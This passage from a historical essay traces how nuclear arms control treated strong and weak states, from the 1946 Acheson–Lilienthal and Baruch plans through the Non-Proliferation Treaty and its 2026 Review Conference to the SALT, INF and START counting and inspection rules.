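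The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 called an activity dangerous if, as it stood or after "subtle alterations", it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb, which were obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that material into a weapon. Countries could carry out other activities under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which would be hard to make into explosives. By the consultants' estimate, for each kilowatt these safer reactors generated, the dangerous plants that made their fuel would have to generate about one as well, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay an international monopoly. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the proposed international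 Authority to do enough research to redraw it.

The Authority's plants would still have to be in some country, whose army could easily overpower a United Nations guard. The consultants therefore proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized those on its soil, others could take over similar ones on theirs, and the first would gain no decisive lead. The consultants told their American readers that as long as all the big plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

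This arrangement would have given the parties some protection even if the Authority collapsed. But the balance would have been rough, because only governments with a plant on their territory could respond directly, and one that had prepared in secret would start ahead. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch estimated at the United Nations that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had already built other facilities.

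The consultants also had to plan for the years before the balance existed. They thought other countries would catch up within five to twenty years anyway, so the United States would be giving up a temporary lead. It would hand over its mines, plants, bombs and knowledge in stages. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, because everything else depended on it, but governments could negotiate most of the remaining order. The American plants would stay on American soil throughout. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) says that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

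Every party would eventually have the same rights, but the schedules would differ, and the strongest state would keep its weapons longest. The Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists to its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international Authority and the spreading of plants around the world, but added punishment for violations. A state would commit an international crime if it illegally possessed a bomb, separated bomb material, seized the Authority's property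 or obstructed its work, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. According to Time, delegates complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch did not say who would certify that the system was working.

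Abolishing the veto on punishment would have formally treated the five permanent members alike, since all of them would lose it. But the Soviet Union would have lost more protection than the United States, which in 1946 could count on a friendly majority in the United Nations. Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the Commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A later vote on whether to punish Moscow might well have divided in the same way.

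The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had offered a counter-plan on 19 June. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the parties would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws against violations within six. Gromyko insisted on sovereignty, so each nation would punish offenders within its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing weapons bans that governments had broken, as reported in *Soviet's Proposal* on Papers Past.

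Gromyko's proposed ban, like Baruch's proposal to remove the veto, applied equally to all states on paper but suited the government proposing it. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and no foreign inspector would visit the Soviet Union's secret programme. Both proposals aimed to eliminate atomic weapons, but they differed over which side would have to trust the other first. By December, according to a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946), supporters of Baruch's plan were arguing that a ban was an essential part of control but could not by itself protect honest states from cheats.

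Each side also had reasons for its position that had little to do with fairness. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Washington saw the bomb as its answer to Soviet troops in Europe while its own army was going home. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet papers showing that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme, which produced a bomb in August 1949. He probably would not have stopped under any schedule. But the Americans never tested this by offering to halt bomb production early, so historians cannot tell from the archives how much the order of steps mattered.

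### Rights and duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, and American and Soviet leaders worried about which country would be next. In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text. Governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in 1970.

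Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that had done so are also the permanent members of the Security Council, although Taiwan's government still held China's seat when the treaty was signed in 1968. The cutoff date has passed, so no other country can qualify. India exploded a device in 1974 but could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, after giving up its weapons.

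| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every other party |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not give away nuclear weapons or help others to make them | May not make, receive or otherwise acquire them |
| III | No duty to admit inspectors | Must accept international safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | "Inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy | The same right |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same duty |
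| VIII | Each can block an amendment | Only members of the inspection agency's board can |
| X | May leave on three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The same |

The NPT does not forbid the five nuclear-weapon states from having nuclear weapons, but it does not give them a right to the weapons either. Diplomats have long argued about whether the five may keep their weapons permanently or only temporarily.

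The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the safeguards required by Article III. Its inspectors compare a state's records of nuclear material with what is present, and use seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect promptly the loss of a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A non-nuclear state therefore has duties that an outsider can check within months. The main duty in return, to pursue disarmament negotiations under Article VI, has no deadline, numerical target or inspector. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion, but it could not set a deadline.

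Article IV causes a different difficulty. It gives all parties the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", as long as they keep to Articles I and II, but it does not mention enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3–5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Under ordinary assumptions about waste, enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A country that lawfully enriches uranium for fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material. Lilienthal's consultants had listed enrichment among the activities too dangerous for any nation, but the NPT left it under national control.

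### What West Germany and Japan feared

The most serious resistance during the drafting came from American allies with advanced industries. In February 1967 the former West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer called the draft "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after the wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry. The finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, spoke of a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so it was giving up less than Adenauer and Strauss implied. It objected to extending that promise to Moscow and to joining a class of states that excluded Britain and France.

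West Germany also feared that inspectors from the Soviet bloc might steal designs for the centrifuges and new reactors its companies were developing, while American and British competitors faced no inspections. It also wanted to keep open the possibility of a united Europe having its own nuclear force. Japan shared the worry about competitors and insisted that its inspections be no more burdensome than those of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, which had its own inspectors. China's recent nuclear tests also made some Japanese politicians reluctant to renounce the bomb permanently.

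The drafters met many of these points:

- The preamble endorsed inspection by instruments at "certain strategic points", which meant that inspectors need not wander through a whole factory. The model safeguards agreement of 1971 let a state reject individual inspectors and required the IAEA to protect commercial secrets.
- The treaty's first term became 25 years, where the original American and Soviet drafts had proposed an unlimited one.
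- American officials told their allies that the treaty would allow American weapons to stay in Europe under American control, and that a federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members.

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear plants except those with direct national security significance, and said that he was asking no country to accept safeguards that the United States would refuse. Britain made a similar offer within days. France, the Soviet Union and China eventually followed, and all five now have "voluntary-offer" agreements, under which the state lists eligible plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. It inspects very few, because its budget is small and because these states may lawfully have nuclear weapons, so there is no forbidden weapons programme for inspections to find.

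Johnson's offer did almost nothing for verification. But it answered the complaint that inspection would burden only German and Japanese firms, and American companies gave up a little privacy as a sign of respect for their competitors. Inspection was still not reciprocal, because the United States could withdraw a plant from its list and a non-nuclear state could not. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976, by which time it expected treatment comparable to Euratom's. Their hesitation suggests that the concessions helped persuade them to join, although pressure from Washington and dependence on its protection must also have counted.

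The drafters also gave the non-nuclear majority a regular hearing. Parties have met about every five years since 1975 to review the treaty, and they normally decide by consensus. In 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended, they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, Gaillot (2026) counts this extension as a success, along with the 13 disarmament steps of 2000 and the 64-point action plan of 2010. The nuclear powers carried out only some of what they promised in 2000 and 2010. The non-nuclear states had also given up their best leverage in 1995, because the treaty would then continue whether or not the five nuclear powers disarmed.

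### India, China and Iran

In 1998, a few months after India's second round of nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in Foreign Affairs. He was then an adviser to the Indian prime minister and soon became foreign minister. Singh argued that the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 had made the arsenals of five countries permanently legitimate. If those countries felt safer with nuclear weapons, he saw no reason why India should be content without them. He was willing to accept either global disarmament or equal security for all. Germany had claimed equality of rights in nearly the same form in 1932.

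The comparison with apartheid is exaggerated, since states can refuse to sign the NPT and South Africa's black majority had no such choice. Singh's more specific point is harder to dismiss, because the cutoff date of 1 January 1967 rests on no principle and rewards the countries that armed early. India also had a strategic reason to stay out, with a nuclear-armed China on its border and, by the 1980s, a Pakistani programme as well. Its conduct, then and later, is consistent with both motives. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on trade with countries that lack full safeguards, after it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. India gained much of what it wanted in practice without legal recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. Countries that had given up the bomb to get such trade had good reason to feel cheated.

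China's refusal was different because it qualified for the privileged class from the start. Under Mao it denounced the treaty as a scheme by the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly, and it joined only in March 1992. The text had not changed since 1968, so China must have joined because its own circumstances had changed. It had become a nuclear exporter and wanted to repair its reputation after the killings in Beijing in 1989. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. China may have sincerely objected to the monopoly in the 1960s, but joining the privileged group probably became more attractive once it had more to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons.

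Iran, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, complains of a second inequality, among the non-nuclear-weapon states themselves. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all enriched uranium, and Iran says that Article IV gives it the same right. Its opponents reply that the right depends on complying with the treaty's other articles. Iran hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002, the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and in 2006 the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching. The 2015 nuclear deal avoided the dispute by restricting enrichment for a period of years and promising that Iran's programme would afterwards be treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. The United States left the deal in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above what a power station needs,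 which made its claim to an ordinary civil programme much less believable.

Other countries tried to abolish the two classes. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which applies the same ban to every party. A nuclear-armed state may destroy its weapons before joining, or join and then destroy them by a deadline, which the parties later set at ten years. More than seventy states are parties, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has joined, and no warheads have yet been removed under the treaty.

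### Why most states accepted the lower class

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Others count 190, probably because they leave out North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Most of these governments had no prospect of getting a bomb, so they gave up little by signing. Those that could have built one were often more concerned with how they compared with a neighbour than with the United States. Take two neighbours, C and D, neither of which has nuclear weapons. Suppose each would most like to be the only one armed, would next prefer that neither is, then that both are, and would least like to be the only one unarmed. Each does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with their third choice. If both can promise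 not to arm and inspectors can check, they get their second choice. The American arsenal is the same size in both cases, so C can resent it and still gain by signing.

Argentina and Brazil both denounced the NPT as discriminatory and ran enrichment programmes outside it. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors examine the other's plants on identical terms. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty's inequality had become easier to accept because they were already equal with each other, which mattered most to their security, and because the return of civilian government had calmed their rivalry.

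The same reasoning explains why some states, such as India and Pakistan, stayed out. Their main enemies already had the bomb, so a promise by non-nuclear neighbours was little help to them. Ukraine accepted non-nuclear status in 1994, gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, and received assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent, because Moscow had controlled the launch codes, but other governments have noticed that the assurances did not protect it.

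Defenders of the treaty point to how few states have nuclear weapons. Nine do, and several others with the skill to build a bomb have chosen not to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty was not the only cause, since American alliances and threats also restrained West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. But it turned those private pressures into a general rule with inspectors, which let countries see one another's restraint.

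### Shared enrichment and the fuel bank

If uranium enrichment is too valuable to deny to countries but dangerous to spread, they could share a plant, which would be a smaller version of the 1946 proposal for international control. Attempts to do this since then have given members very unequal access to the shared plant, and proposals for shared AI data centres raise the same problem.

Urenco was the most successful commercially. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it under a 1970 treaty as partners with equal rights, and each eventually had a plant on its territory. The arrangement suited West Germany, which gained enrichment technology without a national programme that might have alarmed its neighbours. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North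 Korea.

Iran's experience with the French-led Eurodif plant was much worse. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect stake of about 10 per cent and lent a billion dollars towards construction. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled its nuclear contracts and demanded its money back, but later asked for its share of the fuel. France refused to deliver any, and the two countries settled the financial dispute only in 1991. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as proof that a share in a foreign plant is not a secure supply. They leave out Iran's own cancellation, but their conclusion is reasonable, because the country where a plant stands can always block deliveries.

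A fuel bank is a more modest form of sharing. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. The investor Warren Buffett gave 50 million dollars towards it through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the United States, the European Union and several other governments supplied most of the rest. The uranium arrived in 2019. A country may buy from the bank at market prices if its normal supply has failed and it cannot find another. It must also have full IAEA safeguards and no unresolved breach before the agency's board.

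Developing states blocked early proposals for the uranium bank in 2009 because they suspected it was a disguised way of taking enrichment away from poorer countries. President George W. Bush had given them grounds for concern in 2004, when he proposed that suppliers sell enrichment technology only to countries that already had working plants. That would have divided states by another cutoff, like the NPT's date of 1 January 1967. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, after its backers made clear that buyers would not have to give up any rights under Article IV of the NPT.

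The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan has provided little evidence about equal access so far, because the commercial market has kept working and no country is known to have drawn on the bank. Its rules are the same for every buyer, but Iran could not have qualified. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China to get the uranium out. The uranium must then be made into fuel rods, and few countries have factories that can do this. A buyer in a dispute with a great power could therefore meet every condition and still face delays in getting its fuel.

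In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium. In return, it secured a clause guaranteeing it terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. The clause spares the Emirates the embarrassment of accepting stricter terms than a neighbour, but it also means that an American concession on enrichment to Saudi Arabia could reopen the agreement.

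### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties held their eleventh review conference in New York in spring 2026. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy". He did not put the final draft forward because he judged that he lacked consensus.

The immediate obstacle to agreement was the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on blaming Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The sentence added almost nothing in law, because Article II already forbids every non-nuclear party to acquire nuclear weapons, but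 it applied this general duty to Iran by name after two nuclear-armed states had bombed it. Iran surely objected partly because it felt humiliated, though it also had practical reasons to resist a text that could help to justify more attacks. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a fallback agreement on how to run future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

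Analysts disagree about how much to blame on Iran. Mark Goodman, a former American official, notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. Wan, in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026), thinks the dispute over Iran concealed the weakness of the draft itself. There is good evidence that the draft was weak. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific disarmament measures. The United Nations lists what was removed or reduced between the first draft and the last, including criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to the American–Russian treaty that had expired in February, and the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite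 possession.

The United States said it would accept the weakened draft, and no non-nuclear state had openly vetoed it for being too weak. It might have passed without the sentence on Iran, though Chatham House is more doubtful because disputes over North Korea and Ukraine were also close to breaking out. The inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states explains why so many delegates thought the draft was poor, but it does not seem to be why they ultimately failed to adopt it.

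The five recognised nuclear powers also disagreed about whether their duties should be equal. The United States wanted all five to join arms control talks. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, called this an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the United States and Russia held 90 per cent of them. China has the same legal status as those two countries but claims lighter duties because its arsenal is smaller.

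BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) argues that repeated failure reflects a deeper loss of reciprocity, with only one side being asked for restraint. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they could not assume others would keep their promises if they did not keep their own. For now, the non-nuclear states have little leverage. The next review is in 2031, and the NPT stays in force whether or not that review succeeds. A dissatisfied state can complain, sign the ban treaty, or leave with three months' notice, which would expose it to sanctions and perhaps to its neighbours' bombs.

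## 1969–2026: American and Soviet searches for parity

The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the NPT's privileged class, and from 1969 they negotiated limits on their own nuclear weapons as formal equals. Neither could dictate terms to the other. But their forces differed so much in kind that each could always find a measure on which it was behind, and American senators protested inferior treatment about as loudly as Soviet and Russian officials did. Powerful states, as well as weak or defeated ones, therefore complain of unequal terms. The last treaty limits on the two arsenals lapsed in February 2026, and China, which has far fewer warheads, has declined to negotiate a replacement with them.

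### Two arsenals with no common unit

By 1969 the United States had stopped adding missile silos and was working on MIRVs, warheads that share one missile but fly to separate targets. The Soviet Union was still building silos, many of them for much larger missiles.

Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and its rival has 1,500 larger missiles with one warhead each. The rival leads by three to two in missiles but trails by two to one in warheads. If each of its missiles can lift three times the weight, it also leads by more than four to one in throw weight, the total payload a missile force can deliver, and could later use the spare capacity to add warheads. The rival would have to cut under an equal limit on missiles, and the first country would have to cut under an equal limit on warheads. American and Soviet forces differed in roughly this way in the early 1970s,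 and an AI treaty would face a similar choice of what to count.

Geography and alliances made the two sides' forces harder to compare. American aircraft in Europe and on carriers could bomb Soviet cities, but Soviet aircraft of similar range could not reach the United States. Britain and France had nuclear missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, while no Soviet ally had nuclear weapons of its own. The Soviet Union also had a hostile China on its border.

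In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed twelve Basic Principles for relations between their countries. The text circulated by the United Nations called for "recognition of the security interests of the parties based on the principle of equality" and described efforts to gain a unilateral advantage as inconsistent with the two countries' aims. In the version published by The American Presidency Project (1972), the eleventh principle recognised the sovereign equality of all states. Soviet leaders valued the declaration itself because an American president had publicly accepted them as equals.

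Later documents used a fuller formula. Negotiating principles signed in 1973, published in the United Nations treaty series, referred to "each other's equal security interests", and the preamble of the 1979 SALT II treaty, reprinted by the National Academies, referred to "the principle of equality and equal security". The two governments read these words differently. American negotiators mostly took them to mean equal numbers of the weapons that the two countries could fire at each other. Soviet negotiators wanted to count everything that could hit the Soviet Union, including allied missiles and American aircraft in Europe, which would have entitled the Soviet Union to a larger force than the American one. The Americans had made a similar argument against Japan in 1934, saying that a country with two oceans to defend needed more ships.

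The table lists the main nuclear agreements from these talks. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Agreement | What the parties counted | American limit | Soviet or Russian limit | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | 1,710 | 2,358 | Bombers, warheads, allied forces |
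| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 | 2,250 | Shorter-range aircraft, allied forces |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 0 | 0 | Missiles on ships and aircraft, allied forces |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 1,600 | Shorter-range weapons |
| | Warheads, under agreed counting rules | 6,000 | 6,000 | Some of the weapons that bombers could carry |
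| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, under agreed counting rules | 1,550 | 1,550 | Stored warheads, shorter-range weapons |

### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each country build two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Equal limits on these defenses were fairly easy to agree on because neither side had built much.

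The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, froze offensive missiles for five years. Article I barred both parties from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. The article was the same for both and contained no figures, but it preserved whatever gap existed on that date. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the totals at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones.

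The protocol, as NTI reproduces it, set explicitly unequal limits for submarines, allowing the United States 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union 950 on 62. According to a narrative of the agreement published by The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States started from 656 tubes and the Soviet Union from 740, and each had to retire an older launcher for every tube it added. The United States, for example, would have to retire 54 older ICBM launchers to reach 710 tubes. The combined totals of ICBM and submarine launchers therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which could have about 38 per cent more.

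The Nixon administration had several reasons to accept this. The United States had about twice as many warheads and roughly three times as many long-range bombers, and the agreement limited neither. According to the encyclopaedia article *SALT Treaties*, the Americans had usable MIRVs five years before the Soviet Union. They also kept their aircraft in Europe, and the agreement did not count their allies' missiles. The Soviet delegation objected to excluding the allies' missiles and declared that if NATO's submarine force grew beyond 50 boats, nine of them British and French, the Soviet Union would be entitled to a matching increase. The United States rejected the claim.

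A secret message home from the Moscow summit, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, defended the agreement against its best-known critic, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state. It argued that the agreement gave the Soviet Union nothing it could not have built anyway, and would slow Soviet gains while the United States prepared a large new programme. Jackson predicted in his own statement that the agreements would speed up the arms race in technology.

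A critique reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) pointed out that this defence compared the agreement with the forces the administration expected the Soviet Union to have in five years without one. A comparison with the forces of 1969, when the talks began, would show a large Soviet gain. The administration's comparison is the better guide to whether a government should sign, since refusing would not have restored the forces of 1969. But it depends on a forecast of the rival's plans, and a sceptical senator had no reason to trust the administration's.

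In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1972), supporters of the agreement cited the American advantages in MIRVs, bombers and overseas bases. Jackson answered that technology could not substitute for numbers. In remarks collected by Arms Control Wonk (2009), he said that "there is no substitute for equal numbers of launchers", with an allowance for differences in throw weight. He had a practical point, because the American lead in MIRVs would last only until Soviet engineers caught up, and the larger Soviet missiles could then carry more warheads.

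Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. The Senate passed it 56 to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, and it became part of the joint resolution by which the U.S. Congress (1972) approved the Interim Agreement.

Senators who backed the amendment objected to a treaty that forbade the United States to match the Soviet Union, much as Japan had objected to the naval ratio. The amendment did not require the country to build more missiles. The United States was richer and had more warheads, yet a majority of its senators would not accept a lower number in a treaty again. It is hard to establish whether they felt humiliated, since Jackson also had sincere military worries and wanted more influence over the next round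 of talks. But the word "inferior" concerns rank as well as security, and it was easier to explain to voters than a comparison of silos, bombers and MIRVs.

### Equal totals at Vladivostok and in SALT II

American negotiators now had to secure equal numbers for both sides. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists equality in delivery vehicles among their main aims when the next talks began. The Soviets still wanted to count American aircraft based near their borders.

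President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have a combined total of 2,400 ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev stopped insisting that American forward-based aircraft be counted, and Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its heaviest missiles. The totals met Jackson's test, but he complained that they were too high and did not account for throw weight.

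The two governments also argued over which weapons counted toward the equal totals. The Soviet Backfire bomber could perhaps reach the United States on a one-way flight, while new American cruise missiles could be launched from aircraft or ships. An American working paper of November 1975, the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, proposed leaving the Backfire and the shorter-range cruise missiles unlimited for the time being and counting mobile ICBMs. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Its preamble, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, started from the Basic Principles of 1972. Brezhnev gave a separate written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range or build it faster.

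SALT II lowered the ceiling to 2,250 launchers and bombers by the end of 1981. When the two sides exchanged figures, the United States declared 2,283 and the Soviet Union 2,504. This required the United States to remove 33 and the Soviet Union 254. The exchange was also a Soviet concession, because Soviet negotiators had never before supplied official totals for their own forces.

But the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for heavy missiles and allowed the United States none. Each of the newest heavy missiles could carry ten warheads, so this class alone could deliver about 3,000. American planners did not especially want such missiles, but opponents now had another inequality to cite. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a television programme from the ratification debate, supporters praised the first equal ceilings on both arsenals.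 Critics answered that the treaty "only appears to be equal" and failed the standard of Jackson's amendment, and Jackson himself called it appeasement.

Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the treaty never came into force, though both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. The equal totals met the wording of the Senate's demand, but the senator who wrote it judged parity by throw weight once launchers were equal. A government that negotiates for equal numbers may therefore find that its critics at home have already begun judging equality by a different measure.

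### The INF Treaty and reciprocal inspection

In the INF talks of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided choosing a ratio by agreeing that neither would keep any of the missiles under negotiation. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. Soviet negotiators at first demanded the right to a force equal to the American, British and French missiles combined, but the United States would not bargain over its allies' weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually dropped the demand, and he and President Ronald Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987.

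Both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To reach this shared limit by the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 destroyed by the United States. The bargain looks better for the Soviet Union when judged by the threats it removed, because the American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while none of the Soviet missiles in this class threatened the American mainland. Some Soviet officers still resented the deal, particularly the loss of the SS-23, which they insisted had a range of only 400 kilometres and should have been exempt.

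The treaty also needed a new kind of verification. Under SALT, each side had counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites could not show what was inside a shed, and mobile missiles were easy to hide. The Soviet Union had long treated foreign inspectors as licensed spies, and in 1946 it had objected to admitting them while the Americans kept their bombs. There were a few precedents for mutual access. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time, and in 1986 the Soviet Union agreed at Stockholm to let other European states inspect its military exercises.

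The INF Treaty went much further by giving both parties the same inspection rights. Inspectors first checked the declared inventories at missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Afterwards, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors living outside one of the other's missile factories to check large vehicles as they left.

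The factory rule shows how far the drafters went to avoid one-way inspection. American inspectors had a technical reason to be at Votkinsk, near the Urals, because the Soviet Union assembled another missile there with a stage that looked like part of the SS-20. The United States had no matching plant. The treaty required a party without one to open a former missile factory instead, so Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, where a company had made motors for the Pershing II. They were unlikely to find anything, but their presence let the Soviet government tell its officers and public that the two countries were watching each other's factory gates on the same terms.

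Reciprocity also restrained the stronger side's demands. For years the Reagan administration had asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, which was safe while Moscow refused. When Gorbachev was willing in 1987 to accept very intrusive inspection, American intelligence agencies and defence companies had to consider having Soviet inspectors at their own sites, and Washington cut back its proposal.

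START I, signed in July 1991, extended inspection to long-range forces, with twelve kinds of visit and more monitoring at factory gates. It also dealt with the old quarrel over what to count by limiting several things at once. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads under the counting rules, and 3,600 tonnes of missile throw weight. The Soviet Union had to halve its heavy missiles to 154. In return, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold, which helped the Americans because they had more bombers. Using several counts was clumsier than setting a single ceiling, but it addressed each side's main complaint.

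Reciprocity weakened as the two countries' missile industries diverged. By the late 2000s Russia was still building missiles at Votkinsk, while the United States was making few new ones. Russian negotiators regarded the permanent American presence at Votkinsk as one-sided, and it ended with START I in December 2009.

The INF Treaty's ban, which applied equally to both sides, lasted much longer but had a similar weakness. It did not bind China, Iran or other countries that were building missiles in the same range, so it put both parties at a greater disadvantage as those countries armed. Russian leaders complained about this from the mid-2000s. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. When the Trump administration withdrew in 2019, it cited the Russian violation and also complained that China was unconstrained.

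### Equal ceilings for two alliances

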